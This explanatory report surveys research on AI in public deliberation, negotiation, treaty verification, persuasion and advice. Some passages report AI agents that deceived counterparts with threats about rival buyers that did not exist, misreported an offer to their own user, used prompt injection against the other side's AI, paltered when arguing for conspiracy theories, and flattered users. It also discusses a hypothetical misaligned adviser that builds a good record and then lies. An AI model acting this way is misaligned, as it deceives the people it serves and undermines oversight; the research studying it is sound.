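Public deliberation changes little unless somebody with power acts on it. Tessler and colleagues describe a case without AI in which officials did act. In the early 2000s, many people thought the American system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair. Several rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and advocates produced a new formula that weighs ten factors. Both medical staff and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years. AI could have summarised the comments much faster, but it's unclear how much of the delay came from reading them and how much from deciding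 whose claim to a kidney should count for more.

Taiwan's government has used Polis often. In the best-known case, it asked the public in 2015 how to regulate Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on requirements such as insurance and proper licences for drivers, and the government later introduced rules along those lines. The participants couldn't oblige it to do so, and since many officials would have wanted insured and licensed drivers anyway, it is hard to tell how much the consultation changed the decision.

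In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to ask residents what they wanted from the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, many more than could have attended a town meeting, and an AI tool from Google summarised their comments. In terms of Fishkin's trilemma, the exercise did well on participation. But participants were self-selected, so they may have differed from other residents, and voting on short comments involves less thought than a weekend of discussion. Officials can also adopt only the popular ideas they already liked.

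To measure a consultation's influence, councillors could write down what they expect to do and seal the document before the consultation begins. They could also promise to respond publicly to every proposal with support across opposing groups, and give reasons for any they reject. A year later, residents could compare the council's actions with the document and the proposals. If the council had done only what it already planned, the consultation would have had little influence, even if residents had enjoyed it and largely agreed with one another.

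Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation in ways that serve democracy. Whoever chooses the questions, the participants and the software gains some control over the agenda. Reisman (2025), in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, writes that AI "cannot bestow legitimacy", because a democratic decision gets its legitimacy from the way people make it.

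### Sending an AI representative

All these tools still require people's time. In 2026 researchers launched Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion in the user's name, propose group statements and rank the ones that other agents propose. The site combines the rankings to choose a winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and they receive a weekly email request to review one of its actions.

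*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 140 discussions, which involved 159 agents. Of the 91 users with site-hosted agents who had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their opinions or may never have looked at them. Correcting an agent's notes does not change the opinions it has already submitted in other discussions.

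The agents' opinions were also suspiciously similar. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, opinions averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them without interviewing their users about the topic, and 0.649 when they did the interview first. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who chose to be interviewed may have differed from the others. But the pattern suggests that when agents lack information about their users, they may substitute the model's own views. Longer notes about a user didn't make the agent's opinions more distinctive.

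The site's winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges generally rated them as representing the agents well, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model that researchers had prompted to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether those statements were representative, and no users rated them, so the scores are weak evidence of whether people would have felt represented. A better test would have users write their own opinions and rank the statements before seeing what their agents had done. Researchers could then check how often the agents had changed the outcome.

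A cheaper option is to leave people out and ask AI systems to simulate a public debate. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared simulated groups with real ones on a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7. Shao created one AI agent for each member of 100 human groups, gave it that person's initial answer and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

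In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, the humans fully agreed 51 per cent of the time. The simulated groups did so 85 per cent of the time with a model in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words such as "maple" and "candle", so that the model couldn't rely on remembering the famous answer. In reasoning mode, 99 of the 100 groups still agreed, but 74 per cent agreed on a wrong answer.

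Persuasion explains only part of this agreement. When Shao stopped the agents from seeing one another's messages in the original puzzle, 91 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups still reached identical answers. Copies of the same model had mostly come to the same conclusion separately, much as AI forecasters tend to make the same mistakes.

A ministry that tested a policy on simulated citizens could therefore mistake the uniformity of one model's answers for public support. To guard against this, it would need to put some of the same questions to real citizens, and repeat this whenever it changed the model or the topic. It couldn't just assume that real people would agree somewhat less, because Shao found the opposite error on a subjective task, where the simulated groups agreed too little.

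## Negotiating and verifying agreements with AI

A town that has worked out what its residents want from a data centre still has to reach an agreement with the company that wants to build it. Two obstacles, which call for different tools, can keep them from finding a deal that would leave both better off. Either side may hide what it wants because revealing it would weaken its bargaining position, or neither may trust the other to keep its word.

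| Obstacle | Tool | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds the deal | Automated search | Compares huge numbers of possible packages |
| The parties hide what they want | Confidential mediator | Hears each side in private and reveals only a proposal |
| The parties don't trust each other to comply | Monitoring with *structured transparency* | Lets a party check one agreed fact without seeing the confidential data behind it |

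### Finding a better deal

Suppose the town and the company disagree about how much noise the cooling fans may make at night and how much the company should pay towards local roads. Each side divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about each.

| | Town | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time noise | 80 | 30 |
| Road payment | 20 | 70 |

If they meet halfway on both issues, which looks fair, each side gets 50 of its 100 points. Both sides do better if the company accepts the town's noise limit and pays nothing for the roads, which gives the town 80 points and the company 70.

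Two sensible people could find that trade without help, but ten issues with four options each allow more than a million packages. Software could score all of them if it knew how much each side valued each option. Forethought suggests that AI delegates, like those negotiating a bill in Congress in Vaintrob's example, should also check back with the people they represent when something important is unclear, and explain what it would take to get more.

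### Why a mediator can't guarantee honesty

The search depends on the information the parties provide. A confidential mediator removes one reason to lie, the fear that the other side will exploit a truthful answer. But a party can still gain by misleading the mediator.

Suppose the company would pay up to $60 million for a piece of the town's land, and the town would accept anything above $40 million. The mediator promises to set the price halfway between the figures they report. If both are honest, the price is $50 million and each side gains $10 million. If the company reports $50 million instead, the price drops to $45 million and its gain rises to $15 million. The town has a similar incentive and may report $55 million. If both misreport in this way, the mediator concludes that no deal is possible, and each side loses the $10 million it would have gained by being honest.

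In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, where either might value it more. They proved that if both act in their own interest, no pricing formula or other bargaining procedure can complete every sale that would benefit both while leaving each side free to refuse and requiring no outside money.

The loss may be tolerable. If each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. It misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the sales with the least to gain, so the parties still capture about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

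The theorem assumes that the mediator can't check what the parties say. An AI mediator with access to the town's accounts could check what road repairs cost, but not how much residents hate noise. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by lying to a mediator, and hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps or the parties can't easily tell when it would. The second kind of design seems easy to defeat, because a party could ask its own AI adviser to work out when to lie.

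### Experiments with AI mediators and negotiators

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) avoided the honesty problem by showing the mediator both sides' stated preferences. In their experiment, 164 people each played an online seller in a text dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, and the two sides argued about a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies. Some participants had a mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none.

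The parties failed to reach a deal in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. Chance could explain these differences. When the two sides' priorities differed more, giving them more to gain from a trade, the AI mediator tended to produce higher joint scores than the human one, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.056). Disputes that ended without a deal scored zero, so the higher scores could reflect more deals rather than better ones.

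The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Sellers also expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI's messages. These results are promising, but professional mediators would be harder to outperform.

AI may also help people prepare for a negotiation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 20 people prepared with an AI system and 18 with human mediators. Both groups became more confident about the outcome, but neither became significantly more ready to see the other side's perspective.

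Some familiar rules of bargaining still apply when AI agents negotiate with each other. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people to write instructions for agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very old model. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations. Friendly agents reached more deals, so they earned more points overall when there were several issues to trade, but they got less from each deal. Dominant agents got more from each deal. Some agents also gained from *prompt injection*, planting instructions in a message for the other side's AI to follow.

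More recent models got better terms when they could consult the user they represented. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, using another model to play the user. The side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average, and 26 per cent more in a game about dividing $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But having a user made no significant difference in two games where the parties privately valued several items differently and could both gain by trading them. The improvement therefore seems to have come more from tougher bargaining than from finding joint gains.

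Having a user also made the agents less trustworthy. They misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often, for example by threatening to turn to rival buyers who didn't exist. In 14.3 per cent of games they misbehaved towards their own user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when it was actually $48. Users had to approve the final deal but couldn't read the agents' conversation, so human approval is a weak safeguard unless the person can check the record.

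### An advantage the losers didn't notice

If one side has a better agent, it can take more of the gains. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. The agents made 186 real deals worth just over $4,000 without checking back with the employees. Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5.

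On average, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference.

People didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results. The participants were colleagues trading small items, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 per cent more. But even 2 per cent of a large contract is a lot of money, and a small country negotiating with a large one couldn't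 rely on its sense of fairness to notice that its agent was losing.

Both sides in a negotiation could agree to use the same model, which would remove the gap between their agents. But both agents might then overlook the same good trade, just as AI forecasters often make the same mistakes.

### Checking a fact without seeing the data

Finding a good deal doesn't help if neither side believes the other will keep it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties don't trust each other. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 petition wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

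Inspectors would need to check what a data centre was doing without learning its owner's secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for the first part of that job. The whole process would work like this:

1. A tap on each cable between the data centre and the outside world converts the traffic into *hashes*, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data.
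2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into a sealed facility.
4. Computers there rerun the recorded work and check that it matches the hashes and obeys the treaty.
5. The inspectors learn only the agreed answer, such as whether the operator was running an approved model.

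The device would also rewrite details in which an operator could hide information, such as the timing of messages. A passive splitter on the inspectors' cable would let the operator see everything the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

Random checks can catch fairly rare cheating. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, no matter how much traffic there is. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

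So far this device is only a specification, and it wouldn't cover a data centre that nobody had declared. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a country that cheats would use a secret site, and inspectors have no other way to find it. If they had a 96 per cent chance of catching cheating at declared sites, their overall chance of catching it would be about 29 per cent, which is below the one-third needed to deter cheating in the earlier example of two countries in a race.

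### From working parts to a working system

Researchers have shown that some parts of the verification process work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduced the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip. Without exact reproduction, a cheat could blame a mismatch on harmless rounding differences. The method works only if the inspectors know details such as the software version and how many requests the chip was handling at once. According to Lawfare, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated privacy-preserving checks that use code both sides can inspect.

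Recording training adds more overhead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system that added 11 to 36 per cent when it recorded evidence during fine-tuning. The paper also warns that an operator can build a model that looks large but does only the work of a much smaller one, and still prove that the model ran correctly. A country could use this trick to account for computing power that it was secretly using for something else.

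A *zero-knowledge proof* would let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that such proofs required enormous amounts of extra computing in early 2025. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that this overhead has since fallen a good deal. According to the report, current methods can prove which version of a model is running, but many other approaches aren't ready for use at scale.

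The next step is to test whole systems against people trying to defeat them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two such efforts. Amodo, an engineering firm with a commercial interest in the field, is building a pilot that taps and reruns the work of a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

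Several problems would remain even if these pilots succeeded. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that evaluators still can't reliably measure what the most advanced models can do. False alarms could also destroy an agreement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one honest record in a million failed because of a hardware fault, they would get several false alarms daily. If inspectors ignored these, cheats could blame real violations on hardware faults, but if a government treated each one as a violation, the treaty would soon collapse. The draft therefore calls for both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

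Some promises are harder to verify than limits on training. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) had already warned that detailed rules for mobile AI devices, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. It described large data centres as more promising, provided that governments installed special hardware and built a data centre that both sides had verified. Chinese and Western researchers are working on the problem together, and their *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of varying maturity based on oversight,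 proofs and infrastructure.

Most of this work is cryptography and engineering. AI would be more useful for questions that require judgement, such as whether a company's research plans violate a treaty. Forethought imagines both sides hiring an AI auditor, which would read one side's confidential files, answer the agreed questions, report any attempt to mislead it, and then delete the files. The auditor would have to distinguish real files from an elaborate forgery, as would one checking a missile factory's production records for an arms treaty. Forethought suggests starting with prototypes that try to detect such forgeries.

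### Cartels, extortion and permanent deals

Tools that help two governments keep a treaty can also help companies keep a price-fixing agreement. Suppose three firms each earn 10 if they compete and 15 if they all charge a high price. A firm that secretly undercuts the others earns 22 if the others don't notice, but only 10 if they catch it early and cut their own prices. Each firm therefore earns more by keeping the agreement only if the chance of catching a cheat is above 58 per cent. At 50 per cent, the cartel would collapse and customers would benefit, but a confidential monitoring tool that raised the chance to 90 per cent would keep the cartel going.

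Coup plotters also have a trust problem, because anyone they approach might report them. A confidential matchmaking service could introduce two officers only if both had already said they were willing. The same service could help dissidents under a dictator find each other, and Forethought points out that this is why tyrants have long tried to limit people's ability to network.

Commitment tools can make threats more effective. Suppose a criminal group demands $40 million from a hospital chain and threatens an attack that would cost the chain $100 million and the group $1 million. If the chain refuses, the group only loses money by attacking, so the chain might not believe the threat. But if the group can prove that its software will attack automatically unless the money arrives, the chain does better to pay. Forethought suggests exploring ways to prove exactly what code a computer is running.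 That would help treaty inspectors, but it would also help extortionists prove that they have automated their threats.

The hospital chain could make the threat worthless by visibly committing never to pay. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If each commits before learning that the other has, the attack goes ahead and both lose.

An agreement that nobody can break can also outlast the reasons for making it. Suppose three leading AI companies agree on how to divide the world's computing power, have software enforce the division, and require all three to approve any change. Ten years later, one company could block a change that everyone else wanted. An expiry date would prevent this but weaken the commitment, because two countries that knew a pause in AI training would end in 2030 might spend 2029 preparing to race.

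### Can developers favour defence?

Forethought proposes speeding up "defence-favoured" versions of these tools, which help people protect themselves more than they help anyone exploit others. It sees little potential for misuse in facilitation that everyone can observe. It also favours software that predicts how an institution's rules will work in practice, if many people have access to it. Otherwise, a small group could use it to find a weakness in a constitution before anyone fixed it.

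Structured transparency could also help citizens oversee powerful institutions. Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An AI system with access to the Post Office's internal records could have compared them with its public statements and alerted an oversight body to contradictions, without publishing the records. Existing watchdogs could start with data they already have, but continuous access would probably require new laws, which the institutions might resist.

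No one has tested these proposals against real cartels or plotters, but the incentives suggest who would benefit from which tools. Three firms can form only 3 pairs, while 1,000 customers can form 499,500, so easier communication should help the customers more. Secrecy is more useful to the firms, but a ban on confidential tools would also rule out treaty verification, which has to protect each side's data.

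A better rule might be to keep the data secret but make the agreement public. Two governments can announce a limit on AI training while hiding their models, whereas a cartel has to hide its existence. A mediation service that published the parties and subject of every agreement would be of little use to a cartel, though it would also be unsuitable for secret peace talks.

The rule would also be hard to enforce on software. A cartel could use an agent built to negotiate a road budget to divide up a market instead, and could run its own copy without publishing anything. Taps and guarded facilities are much harder to misuse in secret because they require physical access to a data centre and its owner's cooperation. The distinction between defensive and dangerous tools is therefore fairly clear for treaty verification but weak for general-purpose negotiators.

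Forethought's case for starting early is stronger for treaty verification than for confidential negotiating agents. Verification has high upfront costs and few paying customers, whereas businesses will pay for negotiating agents anyway, and developing these agents sooner could give price-fixers access to them as early as anyone else.

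## Persuasion, unequal access and dependence

An AI adviser that explains why a treaty is safe is also persuading the official who reads the explanation, which helps if the treaty is safe but does harm if it isn't. Finnveden therefore wants developers to measure *asymmetric persuasion*, which is how much better AI is at convincing people of true claims than of arbitrary ones. If AI is much better with true claims, making it more persuasive should on balance leave people better informed. If it is no better with them, the result depends on who instructs the AI.

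### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The early evidence was encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their specific reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

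In 2026 the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned readers that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September. With 2,044 believers in the main analyses, the reduction was still about 20 per cent.

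Other teams have found similar effects. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) tried the method on conspiracy theories about Covid in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Relative to a control group, their chatbot lowered belief by 7.9 points on a 100-point scale when participants knew it was an AI, and by 13.8 points when it posed as a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had found that the chatbot lowered belief in both cases, with no meaningful difference between them, so the advantage of posing as a person may depend on the topic. Where that advantage exists, persuaders have a reason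 to hide that they are using AI.

The method also works on recent events, when few facts are available. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Chatbot conversations of just under seven minutes lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about seven points, roughly five to seven times as much as a fact sheet did.

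In all these experiments, the AI argued against the conspiracy theory. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also tested the reverse. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had GPT-4o argue either for or against it.

| Version of GPT-4o | Fall in belief when the AI argued against the theory | Rise in belief when the AI argued for it | Asymmetry |
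|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.7 points | 0.94 |
| Standard | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | 1.04 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.2 points | 4.8 points | 1.40 |

The last column divides the first effect by the average of the two. A value of 1 means that truth has no advantage, and 2 would mean that the AI couldn't raise belief in the theories at all. (This treats every theory as false, which is roughly right for the ones people named.)

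OpenAI's own safeguards made no clear difference, but one extra instruction gave true claims a substantial advantage over false ones. This was partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations. Sometimes it began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it set out the facts.

Belief still rose by 4.8 points, even though the AI's claims were about as accurate as when it argued against the theories. The AI was *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an AI could correctly say that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, and leave the listener to infer that it is running them now. Fact-checking each claim separately will not catch this.

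Corrections worked well. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, participants' belief in the theory ended 5.8 points lower than it started. But most people whom an AI misleads won't get an immediate correction from someone who knows exactly what it told them, as these participants did.

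### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

Most political questions are less clear-cut than whether the moon landings happened. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They told each model which position to argue for, gave it one of eight persuasion strategies, and measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale.

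The most persuasive strategy was to give people facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift in opinion.

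But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

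The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, finds this reassuring because it means that models persuade as people do, with evidence and arguments, and have no secret psychological tricks. This is a fair account of the method, but nobody can check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, and a persuader has little reason to be careful if it loses nothing by being wrong.

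By 2026 AI could persuade people better than very skilled humans could. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

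Much of the AI's lead came from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its effect fell from roughly 14 points to 10, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

### When the owner has an interest in the answer

Suppose an AI company offers legislators a free assistant, and they ask it about a bill that would require safety inspections of AI companies. The assistant could list twenty accurate facts, seventeen about the cost of inspections and three about accidents that inspections might prevent. The experiments suggest that this selection would shift the legislators' opinions, that checking each fact wouldn't expose the slant, and that legislators might like the assistant more than one that challenged them. People who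 heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative than did people who heard it argue against one, and their trust in AI rose more.

Finnveden would ban paying an AI company to make its systems more favourable to the payer. That would stop an oil company from buying more favourable answers, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from making its systems favour the company itself.

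Instructing the assistant to argue accurately is the best-tested safeguard, but Costello and colleagues tested it on one model that is now old. The assistant's owner can also remove the instruction without telling anyone, so it would protect legislators only if an outsider could inspect the assistant's instructions.

A limit on the length and speed of replies is easier to check from outside, but it removes less than a third of the effect and would also make an honest assistant less informative.

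The legislators could also have a second AI argue the other side. This would address paltering, because the second debater has a reason to mention the accidents that the first left out. Opposed AI debaters made people more accurate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but the participants had no political stake in the answer, so it's uncertain how well a debate would work on committed partisans.

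### Who gets the best tools first

If rival campaigns have equally persuasive AI, their efforts may largely cancel out. The danger is greater when only one campaign has it. But persuasive ability looks hard to monopolise. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched that of a much larger version of GPT-4o.

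Forecasting and strategic advice may spread less evenly. In October 2026 Hürriyet Daily News quoted Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of the forecasting company Preseen, as saying that hedge funds were the quickest buyers because they move fast when they think they can make money. Veselovsky expected that AI systems would soon dominate prediction markets and leave little profit for small investors who can't afford expensive tools. Another startup, Mantic, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. A company that expects a new rule can start lobbying against it before the rule's supporters have organised.

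AI companies can use a new model before releasing it, so Finnveden expects them, along with governments, to have a big advantage in developing AI advice. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is using an unreleased model to plan its political strategy or only to write code.

Wide release offsets some of this inequality. An opposition party or a newspaper could afford to build a bot like the one that won the 2026 Metaculus Cup. But many bots forecast much worse than the best ones, and people with an inferior tool may not realise it, just as the employees in Anthropic's trading experiment didn't.

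The benefit of wide release also depends on what the first users do with their advantage. A hedge fund that trades on a forecast moves a market price that everyone can see, but a government that takes private strategic advice produces no similar public signal.

Delayed access can matter as much as cost. If the public gets a tool six months after the government does, the opposition can still use it in a budget debate that lasts a year, but not in a crisis that lasts three weeks.

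The best safeguard is probably to give rival institutions the tools at about the same time, as Finnveden suggests. Finnveden also suggests a non-partisan agency that would use AI to inform government decisions, or openly review other AI systems the government relies on. Both ideas are still proposals. A parliament could test the first one cheaply by planting harmful clauses in practice bills. Half of the opposition's researchers would use the government's tool and the other half a public one, and the parliament would count how many clauses each group found.

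### Relying on AI

Equal access to AI won't help people who follow its bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore an unreliable AI adviser. In one experiment, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the AI which answer to defend, so that it was right in the first four discussions with some students and wrong in all four with others. Some students saw the correct answer after each discussion, and others never did.

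In the fifth discussion, the AI always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the students had originally answered correctly. On average, they had been 95 per cent sure of their answer. The table shows how many gave it up.

| | AI right in the first four discussions | AI wrong in the first four discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

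The AI's bad record didn't significantly reduce its influence on students who got no feedback, but those who got feedback learned to resist it. Their trust began high and fell only when they saw the AI make mistakes. In another of the experiments, where everyone got feedback, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. An official who asks an AI about a treaty may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, so the bottom row of the table will usually describe their situation.

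People were better at judging the AI's answers on subjects they knew something about. Jones and colleagues looked at the first discussions in two of the experiments, before the AI had a track record, on questions that students felt sure about. When the AI disagreed with a student, it persuaded them 84 per cent of the time if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. On questions that students were unsure about, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

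People's knowledge therefore seems to provide part of the asymmetry Finnveden wants. If officials let AI do their analysis and gradually know less about their subject, they may become easier to mislead as well as less able to work without help.

Experiments that last less than an hour can't show whether skills fade over months. The elite debaters provide a little evidence that using AI needn't erode skill. After about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. They became only one point more persuasive, which could easily be due to chance. They were also practising for a contest with cash prizes, whereas an official who has an AI write a briefing isn't practising.

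Quick feedback is the best-tested safeguard against trusting a poor adviser. To protect its analysts' skill, a ministry could have them write their own forecasts on one question in five before they see the AI's, and score both. After a year, it could compare them with analysts who always saw the AI's forecast first, to test whether unaided practice preserves judgement, which these experiments didn't examine.

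### Advisers that flatter or deceive

A capable adviser also won't necessarily try to inform its user. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. This is only a correlation, but it fits Anthropic's finding that users tended to like conversations that risked disempowering them. A developer who trains an adviser to earn high ratings could therefore teach it to flatter.

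*Epistemic virtue evaluations* would grade an AI system on habits of honest reasoning instead of on how much people like it. For example, a tester could ask how much money a wealth tax would raise, first as a supporter of the tax and then as an opponent. If the estimate changes with the user's politics, the system is flattering the user. The tester could also check whether the system admits a mistake when someone points it out but keeps its answer when a user merely repeats an objection. To catch paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, the tester could show readers the system's summary of a dispute, then the full file, and see how many change their minds.

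Such tests are cheap, and outsiders can repeat them on each new model. But they can detect only what a system does during the test.

This weakness matters most if an adviser has aims of its own. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that is usually right when it disagrees with its user, so the user learns to listen to it. When it eventually lies about something important, the lie looks just like its many earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

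The experiments by Jones and colleagues come close to this. In the table above, feedback protected students from an adviser with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. With feedback, the adviser with a good record talked 67 per cent of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38 per cent without it. The best safeguard against an incompetent adviser can therefore help one that builds a good record before misleading people.

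Random checks are unlikely to catch a rare lie. If an adviser gives 500 answers and lies in one of them, staff who check 50 at random have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. They should prioritise the answers with the most at stake.

Officials could also ask for the AI's answer without its argument. When students saw only a one-line statement of the wrong answer, 17 per cent adopted it, compared with 42 per cent of those who discussed it with the AI. But officials often need the argument to judge whether the advice is good.

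One writer replying to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* is less worried, because politicians have always relied on technical advisers they couldn't fully trust, and democracies have survived. They expect AI advisers to cause similar problems, unless decision-makers can no longer understand the issues even with help and the simple default choices become catastrophic.

That exception could well apply. Officials would defer more as they lost skill, and rapid AI progress could make it dangerous to do nothing. Human advisers also have different aims and compete with one another, but if a government uses copies of one model in every ministry, the copies may all have the same hidden aim and make the same errors.

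Finnveden proposes testing for this with a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker. People would forecast events some months ahead with help from an AI. In some groups the AI would be as helpful as possible, and in others the red team would make it as subtly misleading as possible. Researchers would check whether users noticed and measure how much worse their forecasts were.

The existing experiments are small versions of this test, and their results are discouraging. After their adviser had been wrong four times in a row, students realised it was unreliable, but thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to be following instructions to mislead them. However, they had five minutes per discussion and weren't allowed to look anything up. A more realistic test would use experienced officials and give them a week, their usual staff and a rival company's model, adding these one at a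 time to see which exposed the deception. Finnveden thinks that if officials still made terrible forecasts with all that help, people should assume a scheming AI could also mislead them about the more distant future.

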